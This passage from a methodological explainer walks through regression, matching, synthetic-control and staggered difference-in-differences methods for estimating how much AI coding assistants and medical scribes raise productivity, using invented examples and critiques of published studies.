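When both assumptions fail, the true effect can also lie outside the range, and Ding and Li warn that their result does not show whether it is above or below. This is a real risk for DeputyDev, since growing workloads may have turned some engineers into heavy users. The true effect could therefore be below 1,597 lines, the lowest figure in the table.

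### Noisy baselines

A month's PR count is a noisy measure of productivity because it also depends on task size, holidays and how quickly reviewers respond. This noise weakens the link between baseline and later output, which pulls b towards zero. If underlying skill affects who adopts the tool, ANCOVA removes too little of the difference in skill, and the rest ends up in the estimated effect of the tool.

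Suppose skilled engineers adopt a useless assistant, and their skill is worth 4 more PRs a month than non-adopters' in every period. Within each group, half of the variance in a single month's count comes from skill and half from luck. As in the calculation for regression to the mean, the slope is the lasting share of the baseline's variance, here with n months averaged:

b = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/n).

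| Months in the baseline | Slope b | False effect, 4 − b × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 PRs |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 PR |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.3 PRs |

With a perfect measure of skill, b would be 1 and the false effect would disappear. Difference-in-differences gets this case right even with one month of data, because the luck averages out within each group. If struggling engineers had adopted the tool instead, the errors would have been just as large in the other direction, making the useless tool look harmful.

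Tennant and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated Lord's example. They built in a true difference of 6 kg in June between boys and girls of equal September weight. Change scores gave a difference of zero, while ANCOVA gave 7.8 kg with one imprecise September measurement, 7.0 kg with the average of two, and 6.0 kg with the students' true weights.

Noise in the baseline doesn't bias the estimate when the recorded number itself decided who got the tool. The manager who worked from last month's list acted on each person's luck as well as their skill, so the slope of 0.7 is correct, and adjusting it upwards for measurement error would introduce an error. Van Breukelen shows that correcting for measurement error leads back to either ANCOVA or change scores, depending on whether the researcher assumes a real difference between the groups at baseline. The evaluator therefore still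 has to judge why people adopted the tool.

A longer baseline usually helps, but very old months can mislead if people have since changed roles. When backlogs or difficult projects last for several months, the most recent month also predicts the next one better than earlier months do. The evaluator can then enter each month as a separate term and let the regression weight them, instead of averaging them equally.

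### Measurements taken after adoption

Adjusting for the size of each engineer's current project can bias the estimate, because project size, like coding time at Microsoft, may itself depend on the tool. Suppose half of the engineers in each group would complete 10 PRs a month without an assistant and half would complete 12, and the assistant adds 2. Managers then give large projects to everyone who completes at least 12. All the adopters qualify, with an average of 13, but only the stronger half of the non-adopters do, with 12. Comparing people on large projects gives an effect of 1 PR, half the true figure, even though the groups began with identical skills.

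Economists call such variables bad controls and usually advise leaving them out. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, argue that leaving them out can also bias the estimate. If people in different jobs would have followed different trends anyway, leaving out the job adds that difference to the estimate. They give conditions under which adjusting for the variable's value before the treatment is enough. In their study of how job loss affects earnings, losing a job also pushed people into lower-scoring occupations. Their methods gave estimates about 30% smaller than those from either including or leaving out the later occupation. An evaluator of a coding assistant could likewise adjust for each engineer's role in the month before the rollout rather than their current role.

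The baseline must also be measured before workers get the tool. Tata 1mg's baseline quarter ran to the end of March 2025, the month the company launched the generator. This overlap probably matters little, since the tool generated only about 3,000 lines that month. Engineers who know that a licence is coming may also put off suitable tasks until it arrives, which would make their baseline output look too low and their later output too high.

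### Changes that no baseline records

Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2025), in *ANCOVA versus change score for the analysis of two-wave data*, stress that ANCOVA assumes researchers have measured every relevant difference between the groups. A baseline score can stand in for many of these differences, including steady diligence, because they have already affected past output, but not for a difference that begins when the worker adopts the tool.

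Suppose adopters and non-adopters both completed 10 PRs a week last year. In January, some people resolve to get more done, install an assistant and reach 12, while everyone else stays at 10. Their resolve alone would have taken them to 11.5, so the assistant added 0.5. Because the baseline gap is zero, ANCOVA gives the same estimate as difference-in-differences whatever the value of b. Both estimates are 2, four times the true effect. Agreement between the two methods shows only that the groups started close together or that b is near 1.

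A longer baseline would not help, because last year's records do not reflect the resolution. A survey of motivation taken in February would not help either, because the tool could already have changed people's answers.

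## Adopters matched to similar non-adopters

ANCOVA adjusts for adopters' starting output by assuming that later output is linearly related to it. Matching, which doesn't need this assumption, pairs each adopter with one or more non-adopters who looked similar before the tool arrived. The evaluator then uses the non-adopters' later output to estimate what the adopter would have produced without the tool.

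Matching workers on a single characteristic is easy, but hardly any two engineers will match on all of grade, team, type of code, length of service and a year of past output. The propensity score reduces these characteristics to one number, each worker's estimated probability of adopting.

### From characteristics to a comparison

The evaluator first chooses characteristics that may affect both adoption and output, all measured before anyone had the tool. A logistic regression then estimates each worker's score, e:

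log odds of adopting = a + b₁ × past output + b₂ × grade + b₃ × share of front-end code + …

Two people can have the same score for different reasons, such as high output for one and front-end work for the other. But if the model is right, adopters and non-adopters with the same score have the same mix of these characteristics on average, so comparing people with similar scores is enough.

Take an invented company of 100 engineers with only two scores:

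| Score | Adopters | Non-adopters | Monthly PRs without the tool | Monthly PRs with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 6 | 6.5 |

Adopters average 12.5 PRs and non-adopters 7.2, a gap of 5.3. Pairing each adopter with a non-adopter who has the same score gives a comparison average of 10.8 and an effect on adopters of 1.7. The top row has only ten non-adopters, so each has to match four adopters.

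The evaluator can also keep everyone and use weights. Giving each non-adopter a weight of e ÷ (1 − e) produces the same 1.7. Overlap weighting gives adopters a weight of 1 − e and non-adopters a weight of e, so people who were about equally likely to adopt or not count most. Here the two rows count equally, so the estimate is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25. This is a correct average effect for a different group of people than the adopters.

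Before looking at outcomes, the evaluator checks balance, usually with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Evaluators commonly accept anything below 0.1. The evaluator also checks overlap, or whether each adopter has non-adopters with similar scores. Dropping adopters who have none is reasonable, but the estimate then no longer covers them. Matching usually leaves some differences, and *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes that researchers therefore often follow it with a regression or combine it with difference-in-differences.

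### What the score leaves out

Like ANCOVA, matching assumes that nothing unmeasured drives both adoption and output. If workers who resolve in January to get more done are also more likely to adopt the tool, both methods will overstate its effect.

Suppose two engineers in the same grade and team have each completed 10 PRs a month for a year, and only one of them makes the resolution and installs the assistant. Both have a propensity score of 0.4, because nothing in the records distinguishes them.

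In a hypothetical group of 100 such engineers, half make the resolution. Of those, 60% adopt the assistant, compared with 20% of the others, so 40% adopt overall and the score is correct. Engineers who make the resolution complete 12 PRs a month and the others complete 10, with or without the assistant. The 40 adopters include 30 who made the resolution and average 11.5 PRs, while the 60 non-adopters include 20 and average 10.7. The assistant therefore appears to add 0.8 PRs a month, even though it has no effect and the balance table is perfect.

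Adding more predictors of adoption can make matching worse. Since engineers tend to take up a tool when their colleagues use it, a model that includes team membership might push most scores to 0.98 or 0.02. Of 100 engineers with a score of 0.98, only two would be non-adopters, and each would have to be matched to 49 adopters. Those two are also likely to be unusual, such as someone on long leave, whose absence explains both the non-adoption and the low output. If the model predicted adoption perfectly, no adopter would have a match. Matching depends on similar people having made different choices for reasons unrelated to their work. A characteristic that affects adoption but not output is therefore better left out, because including it makes matches harder to find without removing any bias.

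### The Chicago scribe pilot

In July 2024 the University of Chicago Medical Center offered its outpatient clinicians a three-month pilot of an AI scribe from Abridge. Anyone could volunteer after an hour of training. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used the scribe with 478 who did not take part. The comparison used overlap weights built from the clinicians' characteristics and their record-system logs for April to June.

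| Before the pilot | Users | Non-users | Both groups after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 56% | 63% |
| Physicians (the rest were other advanced practitioners) | 94% | 77% | 92% |
| Proficiency score for the record system | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Minutes in notes per appointment | 11.2 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| Hours to close the record of a visit | 86 | 62 | 77 |
| Appointments a month | 105 | 96 | 105 |

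The averages in the last column are identical because of how the method works. Logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every characteristic x, the sum of x × (adopted − e) over all clinicians is zero, where "adopted" is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and e is the estimated probability of adoption. Overlap weights multiply a user's x by 1 − e and a non-user's by e. The difference between the two groups' weighted totals equals that sum, so it is zero however different the groups were. The table therefore gives no independent evidence that the groups were comparable.

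Users spent 8.5% less time in the record system per appointment than non-users weighted to resemble them (interval 3.9% to 12.8%), or 2.4 minutes less by Pearlman and colleagues' conversion. Their discussion calls this a median, but it comes from a model of averages. The medians fell by 2.0 minutes among users and 0.4 among non-users, which would make the difference 1.6 minutes. Users also spent 15.9% less time in notes, or 1.8 minutes less. Pearlman and colleagues found no clear difference in after-hours work or in the length or number of appointments.

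Weighting changed the conclusion for one outcome, the time taken to close the record of a visit. Users' median fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while non-users' rose slightly, but the weighted comparison found no significant difference. Pearlman and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power. Regression to the mean is another possible reason, because users had been much slower than non-users to close their records. It may also have inflated the study's dose-response result. The quarter of users who relied on the scribe most cut their median record time by 5.9 minutes, but they had started at 29.0 minutes, compared with 22.2 for all users.

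Pearlman and colleagues calculate that saving 2.4 minutes on each of 20 patients would free 48 minutes a day. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of change in evening work and appointment numbers. The logs also count time when the record is open while the clinician is talking to the patient, so part of the saving may be less time with a screen open during the visit. Patients might value that, but it does not shorten the clinician's day. However, users turned the scribe on in only 48% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 5 minutes in each.

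The weights cannot adjust for factors the hospital did not record. Pearlman and colleagues name two, the complexity of each clinician's patients and an "early adopter" temperament. The proficiency score probably captures some of that temperament, since it measures how far clinicians had already adopted the record system's features.

### Coarsened exact matching and the open-source Copilot study

In coarsened exact matching, the evaluator sorts each characteristic into a few broad bins instead of estimating a propensity score. Four levels of past commits and four of past PRs, for example, make 16 cells. The evaluator drops any cell that contains only adopters or only non-adopters, then weights people so that each remaining cell makes up the same share of both groups. Narrower bins give closer matches but lose more people. *TV listening and hearing aids* compares hearing-aid users with people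 who owned none. It used only two bins for age and four for a hearing-handicap score, along with three other characteristics, but still lost 98 of its 240 hearing-aid users.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) applied the method to open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers could not see who used it, so they compared projects written mainly in those languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, in the year before the preview and the year after. Their estimates therefore describe the effect of Copilot being available for a project's language. Because they include projects where nobody used it, the effect on actual users could be much larger.

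Matching on past code, commits and pull requests reduced the sample from 2,755 projects to 2,510. Each baseline gap below is the average logarithm for projects in supported languages minus the average logarithm for the other projects.

| | Baseline gap before matching | Baseline gap after matching | Estimated effect before matching | Estimated effect after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | −0.47 (p = 0.008) | −0.22 (p = 0.21) | +17.7% | +22.4% |
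| Commits | −0.19 (p = 0.012) | −0.08 (p = 0.27) | +4.1% | +5.2% |
| Pull requests | −0.14 (p = 0.032) | +0.04 (p = 0.57) | +4.3% | +3.9% |

None of the gaps is statistically significant after matching, but that is a weak test of balance. A gap of −0.22 means that projects in the supported languages had been adding about 20% less code than the comparison projects. Difference-in-differences subtracts any remaining gap, and the estimates are similar with and without matching. For example, rework, the number of commits added to a PR after its submission, rose by 2.4% without matching and 1.9% with it. Imbalance in past activity therefore probably explains little of the result.

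The claim in the paper's title rests on a separate analysis of 1,699 individual contributors, which does not use the matched sample of projects. Core contributors, the top quarter by commits before the preview, made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot lets novices submit more code and leaves experts to check it.

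Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern in commits. Some people were in the top quarter because they had an unusually busy year, and would have made fewer commits the next year anyway. The core contributors in the other languages could show how large that decline was, but the study's published equation has no term for it. Part of the 19% fall may therefore be unrelated to Copilot. The rise in reviews is harder to explain this way, because the researchers did not sort people by how much they reviewed.

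### When matching on past output backfires

Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield showed in simulations that matching on past output, usually the best predictor of later output, can bias a difference-in-differences estimate that was correct without matching. The health-services researcher Melissa Garrido attributes the bias to matching groups that come from different populations.

Matching adopters to non-adopters on past output can create a false effect when the two groups have different averages. Suppose one of two offices gets an assistant that has no effect. Its engineers average 14 PRs a month, while those in the other office average 10 because they submit larger ones. In both offices, half of any engineer's distance from the office average is temporary. Neither average changes, so ordinary difference-in-differences correctly gives zero. Now suppose an evaluator pairs engineers who all completed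 12 PRs last month. Those in the first office were below their office's average, and they rise to 13 on average. Those in the second were above theirs, and they fall to 11. The matched comparison therefore shows a false gain of 2 PRs a month.

Like ANCOVA, matching on past output helps when the groups come from one population and past output determined who got the tool. Garrido's example is a health system that gives technical assistance to providers whose performance falls below a threshold.

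Volunteers within one company fall somewhere between these cases. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, work out when matching is worthwhile if a lasting hidden trait, such as skill, drives adoption and its value changes over time. In the simplest version of their model,

bias without matching = later value of the adopters' advantage − its earlier value

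bias after matching on past output = (1 − r) × its later value,

where r is the reliability of past output, the share of its variance that reflects the trait rather than luck. Suppose adopters' greater skill was worth 4 PRs a month before the tool and would have been worth 5 afterwards without it. Unmatched difference-in-differences is then wrong by 1 PR. Matching on a noisy month with a reliability of 0.5 makes the error 2.5, but matching on a long record with a reliability of 0.9 reduces it to 0.5. The break-even point is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Matching is more attractive the further the groups were from parallel trends and the more months of output the evaluator has. Ham and Miratrix reanalysed a study of Missouri schools that lost their principals, where test scores had already been declining, and concluded that matching had probably reduced the bias.

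Apart from any bias, discarding people during matching makes an estimate less precise. Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, recommend judging methods by mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance. An unmatched estimate with a bias of 1 PR and a standard error of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25. A matched estimate with half the bias but a standard error of 1.2 has a higher one, 1.69. In their model, matching on characteristics alone can raise or lower the variance, but matching on past output as well gives a more precise estimate than matching on characteristics alone.

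Matching may itself make the outcomes of adopters and non-adopters move together before the tool arrives, so checking that they did does not prove the groups are well matched. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) finds that this test does not reliably separate good matching from bad, and recommends reporting the estimate both with and without matching.

### Microsoft's synthetic counterfactual

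A synthetic counterfactual matches a group's whole history instead of matching individuals. The evaluator looks for weights that make the comparison groups' combined output closely match the adopters' output before the tool arrived, then uses those weights to predict what the adopters would have produced afterwards without the tool.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this approach for the command-line agents Copilot CLI and Claude Code. They counted as adopters the Microsoft engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026. The comparison group was a sample of engineers who never used either, divided at random into ten groups. Everyone in both samples had merged at least two PRs in a four-week period before the rollout. The researchers calculated each group's average number of merged PRs per day and used 461 days of earlier data to model how the adopters' average related to those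 of the ten groups. They then used the model to predict the adopters' average over the next 115 days. Adopters merged 24.0% more PRs than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but chance could explain the decline.

Dividing the comparison engineers at random loses much of the benefit of a synthetic control. The method usually draws on units that differ, such as hospitals or states, so that the weights can favour those with a history like the treated group's. In *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, for example, a synthetic control reproduced earlier outcomes more closely than matching did. But ten random samples of the same engineers differ only by chance, so no weighting of them can look much more like the adopters than non-adopters in general do. Grouping the engineers by division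 or past output would have produced more varied groups to weight.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. It gave an effect of −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to +8.6%. This is good evidence that adopters were not already pulling far ahead of non-adopters, but it does not rule out a smaller divergence. If adopters would have gained 8.6% on non-adopters anyway, the agents' effect would be about 14% instead of 24%. The test also covers only the autumn, so it cannot detect anything that began in January, such as a product launch in the divisions that adopted first or a burst of effort at the new year.

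Another problem is that engineers qualified for the comparison group only if they used neither agent through the end of April. As the agents spread, people who moved to a job with little coding were more likely to remain non-users than people who still coded every day. Their falling output would lower the prediction for adopters and inflate the estimated gain. If this made the comparison average 5% too low, the true gain would be about 18%. An evaluator could check for this bias by adding engineers who first used an agent in March or April to the comparison group and counting only their output before that first use.

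### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Nobody can test directly whether an unmeasured trait explains a result, but it is possible to calculate how strong the trait would have to be. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a method that needs only the figures in an ordinary regression table. They describe a hidden trait by two shares: how much it explains of the variation in adoption that the measured characteristics leave unexplained, and how much it explains of the remaining variation in the outcome. The resulting bias is

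bias = √(outcome share × adoption share ÷ (1 − adoption share)) × standard error × √df,

where df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of people minus the number of coefficients. Setting the two shares equal and the bias as large as the estimate itself gives the robustness value:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t| ÷ √df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. A trait that explains less than this of both adoption and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero.

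In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for the method, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace than others, with t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom. That gives f = 0.149 and a robustness value of 13.9%. To judge whether a hidden trait could plausibly be strong enough to eliminate the estimate, they compare it with being female, a measured trait. Women were specifically targeted for violence and also held different views on peace, but a hidden trait three times as strong as being female would still leave about a third of the estimate.

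The same formula gives a rough answer for the Chicago pilot, although Pearlman and colleagues used a different kind of regression. Their interval of 3.9% to 12.8% implies a t of about 3.6. With around 570 degrees of freedom, f is 0.15 and the robustness value is about 14%. If half of all clinicians had some hidden enthusiasm, about 36% of the enthusiasts and only 6% of the others would have had to join the pilot for that enthusiasm to explain 14% of the variation in who volunteered. The enthusiasm would also have to explain 14% of the variation in record time that remained after adjusting for each clinician's earlier record.

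That seems like a lot. Proficiency with the record system differed more between users and non-users than any other measured trait except perhaps being a physician, yet it alone explains only about 4% of the variation in who volunteered. A hidden trait linked as strongly to volunteering would need to explain more than half of the remaining variation in record time to erase the result. The South Korean survey found an even weaker link between motivation and AI use, with motivated workers 6 percentage points more likely to use AI. If half of workers are motivated and half use AI, motivation explains about 0.4% of the variation in who uses it. That is too little to erase an estimate like Chicago's, even if motivation explained all the remaining variation in the outcome.

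These comparisons are informal, and Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn that using a measured trait's figures in this way can understate the bias. A general survey question may also miss the specific frustration that makes a doctor volunteer in July. Still, unmeasured enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the whole saving in Chicago. The size of the saving is less certain, because a trait with shares of about 7% would halve the estimate and make it statistically insignificant.

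Studies of AI tools seldom report such a calculation. Pearlman and colleagues discuss hidden traits only in words, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues rely on their placebo date. Xu and colleagues report one for rework, using economist Emily Oster's method. They estimate that selection on hidden factors would have to be 7.82 times as strong as selection on the measured ones to reduce the effect to zero. Adding the controls lowered the Copilot coefficient from 0.037 to 0.023 and raised the share of variance explained from zero to 82%. The method assumes that hidden factors would shift the coefficient by a similar amount for each percentage point of the remaining 18% they explained. But the controls include a separate intercept for each project, which probably accounts for much of the 82% because some projects always have more rework than others. Those permanent differences reveal little about hidden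 changes that coincided with Copilot's arrival, so the estimate of 7.82 is less reassuring than it sounds.

Other researchers run more checks but give no figure for hidden traits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, where physicians decided visit by visit whether to use a scribe. After adjustment for the patient's age, urgency and number of diagnoses, the area of the department and the physician, visits with a scribe took 73 fewer seconds of documentation during the shift. The main threat to this result is that physicians may have used the scribe for visits they expected to be simple. The researchers therefore looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders, and found little difference. This is a useful test because simpler patients should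 also need fewer orders.

They also shuffled the scribe labels among each physician's own visits 200 times, and the average effect fell to about zero. This is not evidence against confounding, although they present it as such. Shuffling breaks the scribe's link to easy patients as well as its link to documentation time, so the average would have been close to zero even if easy patients explained the entire 73 seconds.

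## Following workers through the month they adopt

Microsoft's synthetic counterfactual covered only engineers who used an agent in one week of January. In most companies, people start at different times, and a staggered difference-in-differences design uses this variation. The evaluator measures how each worker's records changed from before to after the month they adopted the tool, then subtracts the change over the same period among colleagues whose use did not change.

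Suppose Ana starts using a coding assistant in March, Ben starts in June and Carl never does. Ana's change in output from February to March, minus the average change for Ben and Carl, gives one estimate of the effect. Ben's change from May to June, minus Carl's, gives another. Each person's usual output cancels out, and so does anything that affects everyone in the same month. If hundreds of workers start in a dozen different months, a product launch in one of those months biases the estimate less than it would if they had all started at once.

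Researchers usually combine these comparisons in one regression with worker and month fixed effects:

log(PRsᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β × Adoptedᵢₜ + error.

Here α and γ are the worker and month intercepts, and Adopted is 1 from the month the worker starts using the tool and 0 before. The average effect is β, meaning that adoption multiplies a worker's PRs by e^β.

### The event study

A single β cannot show whether adopters were already pulling ahead, or whether the effect grew or faded. An event study therefore estimates a separate coefficient for each month before and after adoption:

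log(PRsᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ δₖ × (1 if worker i is k months from adoption, otherwise 0) + error.

The sum leaves out the month before adoption (k = −1), which is the reference month. If δ₃ is 0.28, adopters' output relative to the comparison group was 32% higher three months after adoption than in the month before it. The coefficients for earlier months work as placebo tests and should be close to zero.

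Flat estimates in the months before adoption are evidence against a steady climb that had already begun. They do not prove parallel trends, which is an assumption about what would have happened after that point without the tool. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that tests of earlier trends often have little power to detect a difference. Suppose adopters gain 1% a month on their colleagues with or without the tool. Six months before adoption they would be only about 5% below the reference level, which is too small a gap to detect with a margin of error of 10 points. Nine months after adoption, the same drift would add about 10 percentage points to the tool's apparent effect.

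Roth and colleagues also point out that publishing only the analyses that pass the test creates its own bias, since some pass by chance despite a real trend.

### When earlier adopters serve as controls

The regression with one β uses people who have already adopted as part of the comparison group for people who adopt later, a fault that economists recognised only in the past decade or so. This does no harm if the effect stays the same size, but it can badly distort the estimate if the effect grows over time.

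In the following example, each worker's output would have stayed constant without the tool. The tool adds 1 PR in a worker's first month of use and 3 in the second.

| Average PRs | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, adopts in month 2 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late group, adopts in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

From month 1 to month 2, the early group gains 1 and the late group gains nothing, which correctly gives an effect of 1. From month 2 to month 3, the late group gains 1 but the early group gains 2, which gives an effect of −1. If the groups are of equal size, the regression averages the two comparisons and estimates an effect of zero, although every adopter benefited. *Difference-in-Differences Methodology* (2019) explains that the regression subtracts the growth in the earlier adopters' gains from the estimate. Roth and colleagues call comparisons like the second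 "forbidden".

Newer estimators avoid them. One, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, takes each group of people who adopted in the same month and calculates

effect in month t = (group's output in month t − its output just before adopting) − the same change among people who have not adopted by month t,

then averages the results over groups and months. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess proposed an alternative in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), called imputation. It first estimates the worker and month intercepts using only months in which people had not adopted. Those intercepts predict what each adopter would have produced in later months without the tool, and the average gap between actual and predicted output is the effect.

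Both methods give the true effects once the example includes a third group that never adopts and stays at 10. The effects are 1 and 3 for the early group and 1 for the late group, an average of 1.67. But by month 3, the only people left for comparison are those who never adopt. If their output had risen to 11 that month, the three estimates would have been 1, 2 and 0, an average of 1. That average would be correct if the whole company had a busy month, but too low if the supposed non-adopters had quietly started using AI.

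The old regression seldom gets the direction of an effect wrong in practice. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the old regression to the averaging method reversed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, and switching to imputation did so in 12.0%. The old and new estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 3.9% of comparisons for averaging and 2.8% for imputation. The averaging method also made standard errors 40% larger on average, compared with 9% for imputation, which can make effects harder to detect in a small company.

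### The order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has the longest record of this kind for AI coding tools. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (PRs) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer ordered developers to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use. The estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the tools' usage logs, 451 of them adopted AI and 113 never did.

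Early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more PRs than other developers before they adopted. Worker intercepts remove only the lasting part of this lead. If early adopters were 20 PRs a month ahead and a tenth of that lead would have disappeared without the tool, the tool's effect on them would be underestimated by 2 PRs a month.

The study's estimates vary widely:

| Estimate | PRs, as a multiple | What it compares |
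|---|---|---|
| Raw growth | 2.09 | PRs per active developer in April 2026 with those in January–April 2025 |
| Baseline regression | 1.42 | Each developer's months with and without AI, allowing for one company-wide shift after June 2025 |
| Calendar-month intercepts added | 1.22 | The same, allowing for a different shift every month |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 1.18, not significant | Adopters with developers who had not yet adopted |
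| Imputation | 1.14, not significant at 5% | Adopters with predictions from months before adoption |
| Accumulated use added to the regression with month intercepts | 1.46 | Predicted output at April 2026 levels of use with output without AI |

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, but this raw growth includes the effects of everything that changed at the company. Turnover does not explain the rise, because the 246 developers present in both periods increased their output by slightly more than the average.

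The baseline estimate of 42% is lower than the raw figure partly because it averages over all months of AI use, not just the last. It may still be too high, because the baseline model allows for only one company-wide shift, in June 2025. Output climbed steeply across the whole company in early 2026, when most developers were using AI, so the estimated effect of adoption includes some of that climb. Giving each month its own intercept removes the shared climb and lowers the estimate to 22%.

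The newer estimators lower the estimate further because they measure the shared rise in output only among developers who had not adopted. Few were left by 2026, and their output was rising too. The small group also makes the estimates imprecise. Judging by its reported significance, the imputation estimate's margin of error runs from about zero to about +30%, so chance could explain much of the difference between 14% and 22%.

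### Is 1.46 the right figure?

The researchers nevertheless treat 1.46 as their main estimate. It comes from a regression with month intercepts and the number of AI-written lines each developer had accumulated. Adoption itself contributes about 12%, and accumulated use brings the total to 46% for an average user in April 2026. They argue that a single average is a poor summary of a growing gain, and that the newer estimators attribute some of AI's effect to calendar time.

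A growing gain does not by itself explain why the newer estimators gave lower results. In the example above, growth pulled the old regression down and the newer methods corrected it upwards, but at this company the newer methods lowered the estimate. The newer estimates would be too low if AI had also raised the output of developers counted as non-adopters, and there is some evidence that it had. Of the 113 never-adopters, 36 had written at least one PR that the company labelled as AI-authored. When the researchers used these labels as well as the usage logs to identify adopters, the baseline estimate rose from 42% to 51%. They report this check only for the baseline regression, although repeating the imputation with the corrected groups would have tested their argument more directly.

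The accumulated-use term is also weaker evidence of lasting growth than it seems. The published total implies that a typical user had accumulated roughly 50,000 AI-written lines by April 2026. Because the term is a logarithm, with a coefficient of 0.025, the first 1,000 lines supply nearly two thirds of its contribution. Developers at this company were already changing about 5,000 lines a month before the target, so they could reach 1,000 AI-written lines quickly. The model therefore predicts a gain of about 33% early on and slow growth later.

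The event study shows much the same pattern. With month intercepts, the gain is 32% three months after adoption, 27% at six months and 41% at nine. With imputation, it is 22%, 16% and 21%, and the last two are not statistically significant. The nine-month figures come only from people who adopted by July 2025, so they may not apply to later adopters.

In the regression with month intercepts, estimates for the earlier months ranged from 1% below the month before adoption to 13% above it, though none differed significantly from it. That reference month may therefore have been slightly low, which would inflate every later gain. A range of about 15% to 40% fits this evidence better than 46%. The 46% figure also assumes that accumulated use caused the extra output, but higher output may instead have led to more use.

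The researchers estimate that AI multiplied the company's total output by between about 1.5, if none of the rise shared by all developers came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. The lower figure assumes that the estimate of 1.46 is correct, so the true effect could be smaller.

The estimated effect also varied with the age of the code. In the baseline regression, adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. A company whose code is mostly old should probably expect a smaller gain than the average.

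### Longer hours, smaller pull requests and the target

A public target gives people a reason to raise the count without doing more work. If every developer had responded the same way, the comparison with colleagues would have cancelled out the effect. The company-wide shift after the announcement was also small, at about 10%. The greater risk is that the most eager developers began splitting their work into smaller pieces at the same time as they adopted AI.

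PR sizes suggest that splitting was not widespread. The median PR grew from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The total amount of code is less reassuring, because in the model used for these checks, which has month intercepts, adoption raised the number of PRs by 15% but lines changed by only 6%, an increase that could easily be chance. The larger rise in code that the researchers emphasise comes from the model without month intercepts, so it includes some of the shared rise over time.

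They also sorted PRs by title. At April 2026 levels of use, new features had grown 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs, so routine maintenance does not explain the increase. After an AI-labelled PR, developers were hardly more likely to submit a fix than expected given their higher overall output, so there was little sign that the extra fixes were for bugs AI had created. A third of PRs had titles that fitted no category, and AI tools tend to write clearer titles than people do, so this check is only rough.

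Developers worked somewhat more. They were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers attribute at most a fifth of the total gain to extra days. But with month intercepts, extra days account for about half of the 15% rise at adoption. That half is also an upper limit, because each additional PR leaves a timestamp and can make an otherwise idle day count as active.

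The PR count did not measure the extra work for reviewers, whose average load doubled. The share of PRs reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but they may not reverse every poor change.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Open-source projects that adopted Cursor had a large gain that soon disappeared. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* identifies adopters by a settings file that configures Cursor for a project, and treats the file's first commit as the adoption date. The study uses the imputation estimator to compare 806 adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor, matched on programming language and on a propensity score built from their monthly activity.

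In the first month, commits rose by 55% and lines added rose to between three and five times what they would have been. Commits were still 14.5% higher in the second month, but after that neither measure showed a significant gain. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29% and commits by a statistically insignificant 3%. Warnings from software that scans code for problems rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and those increases lasted.

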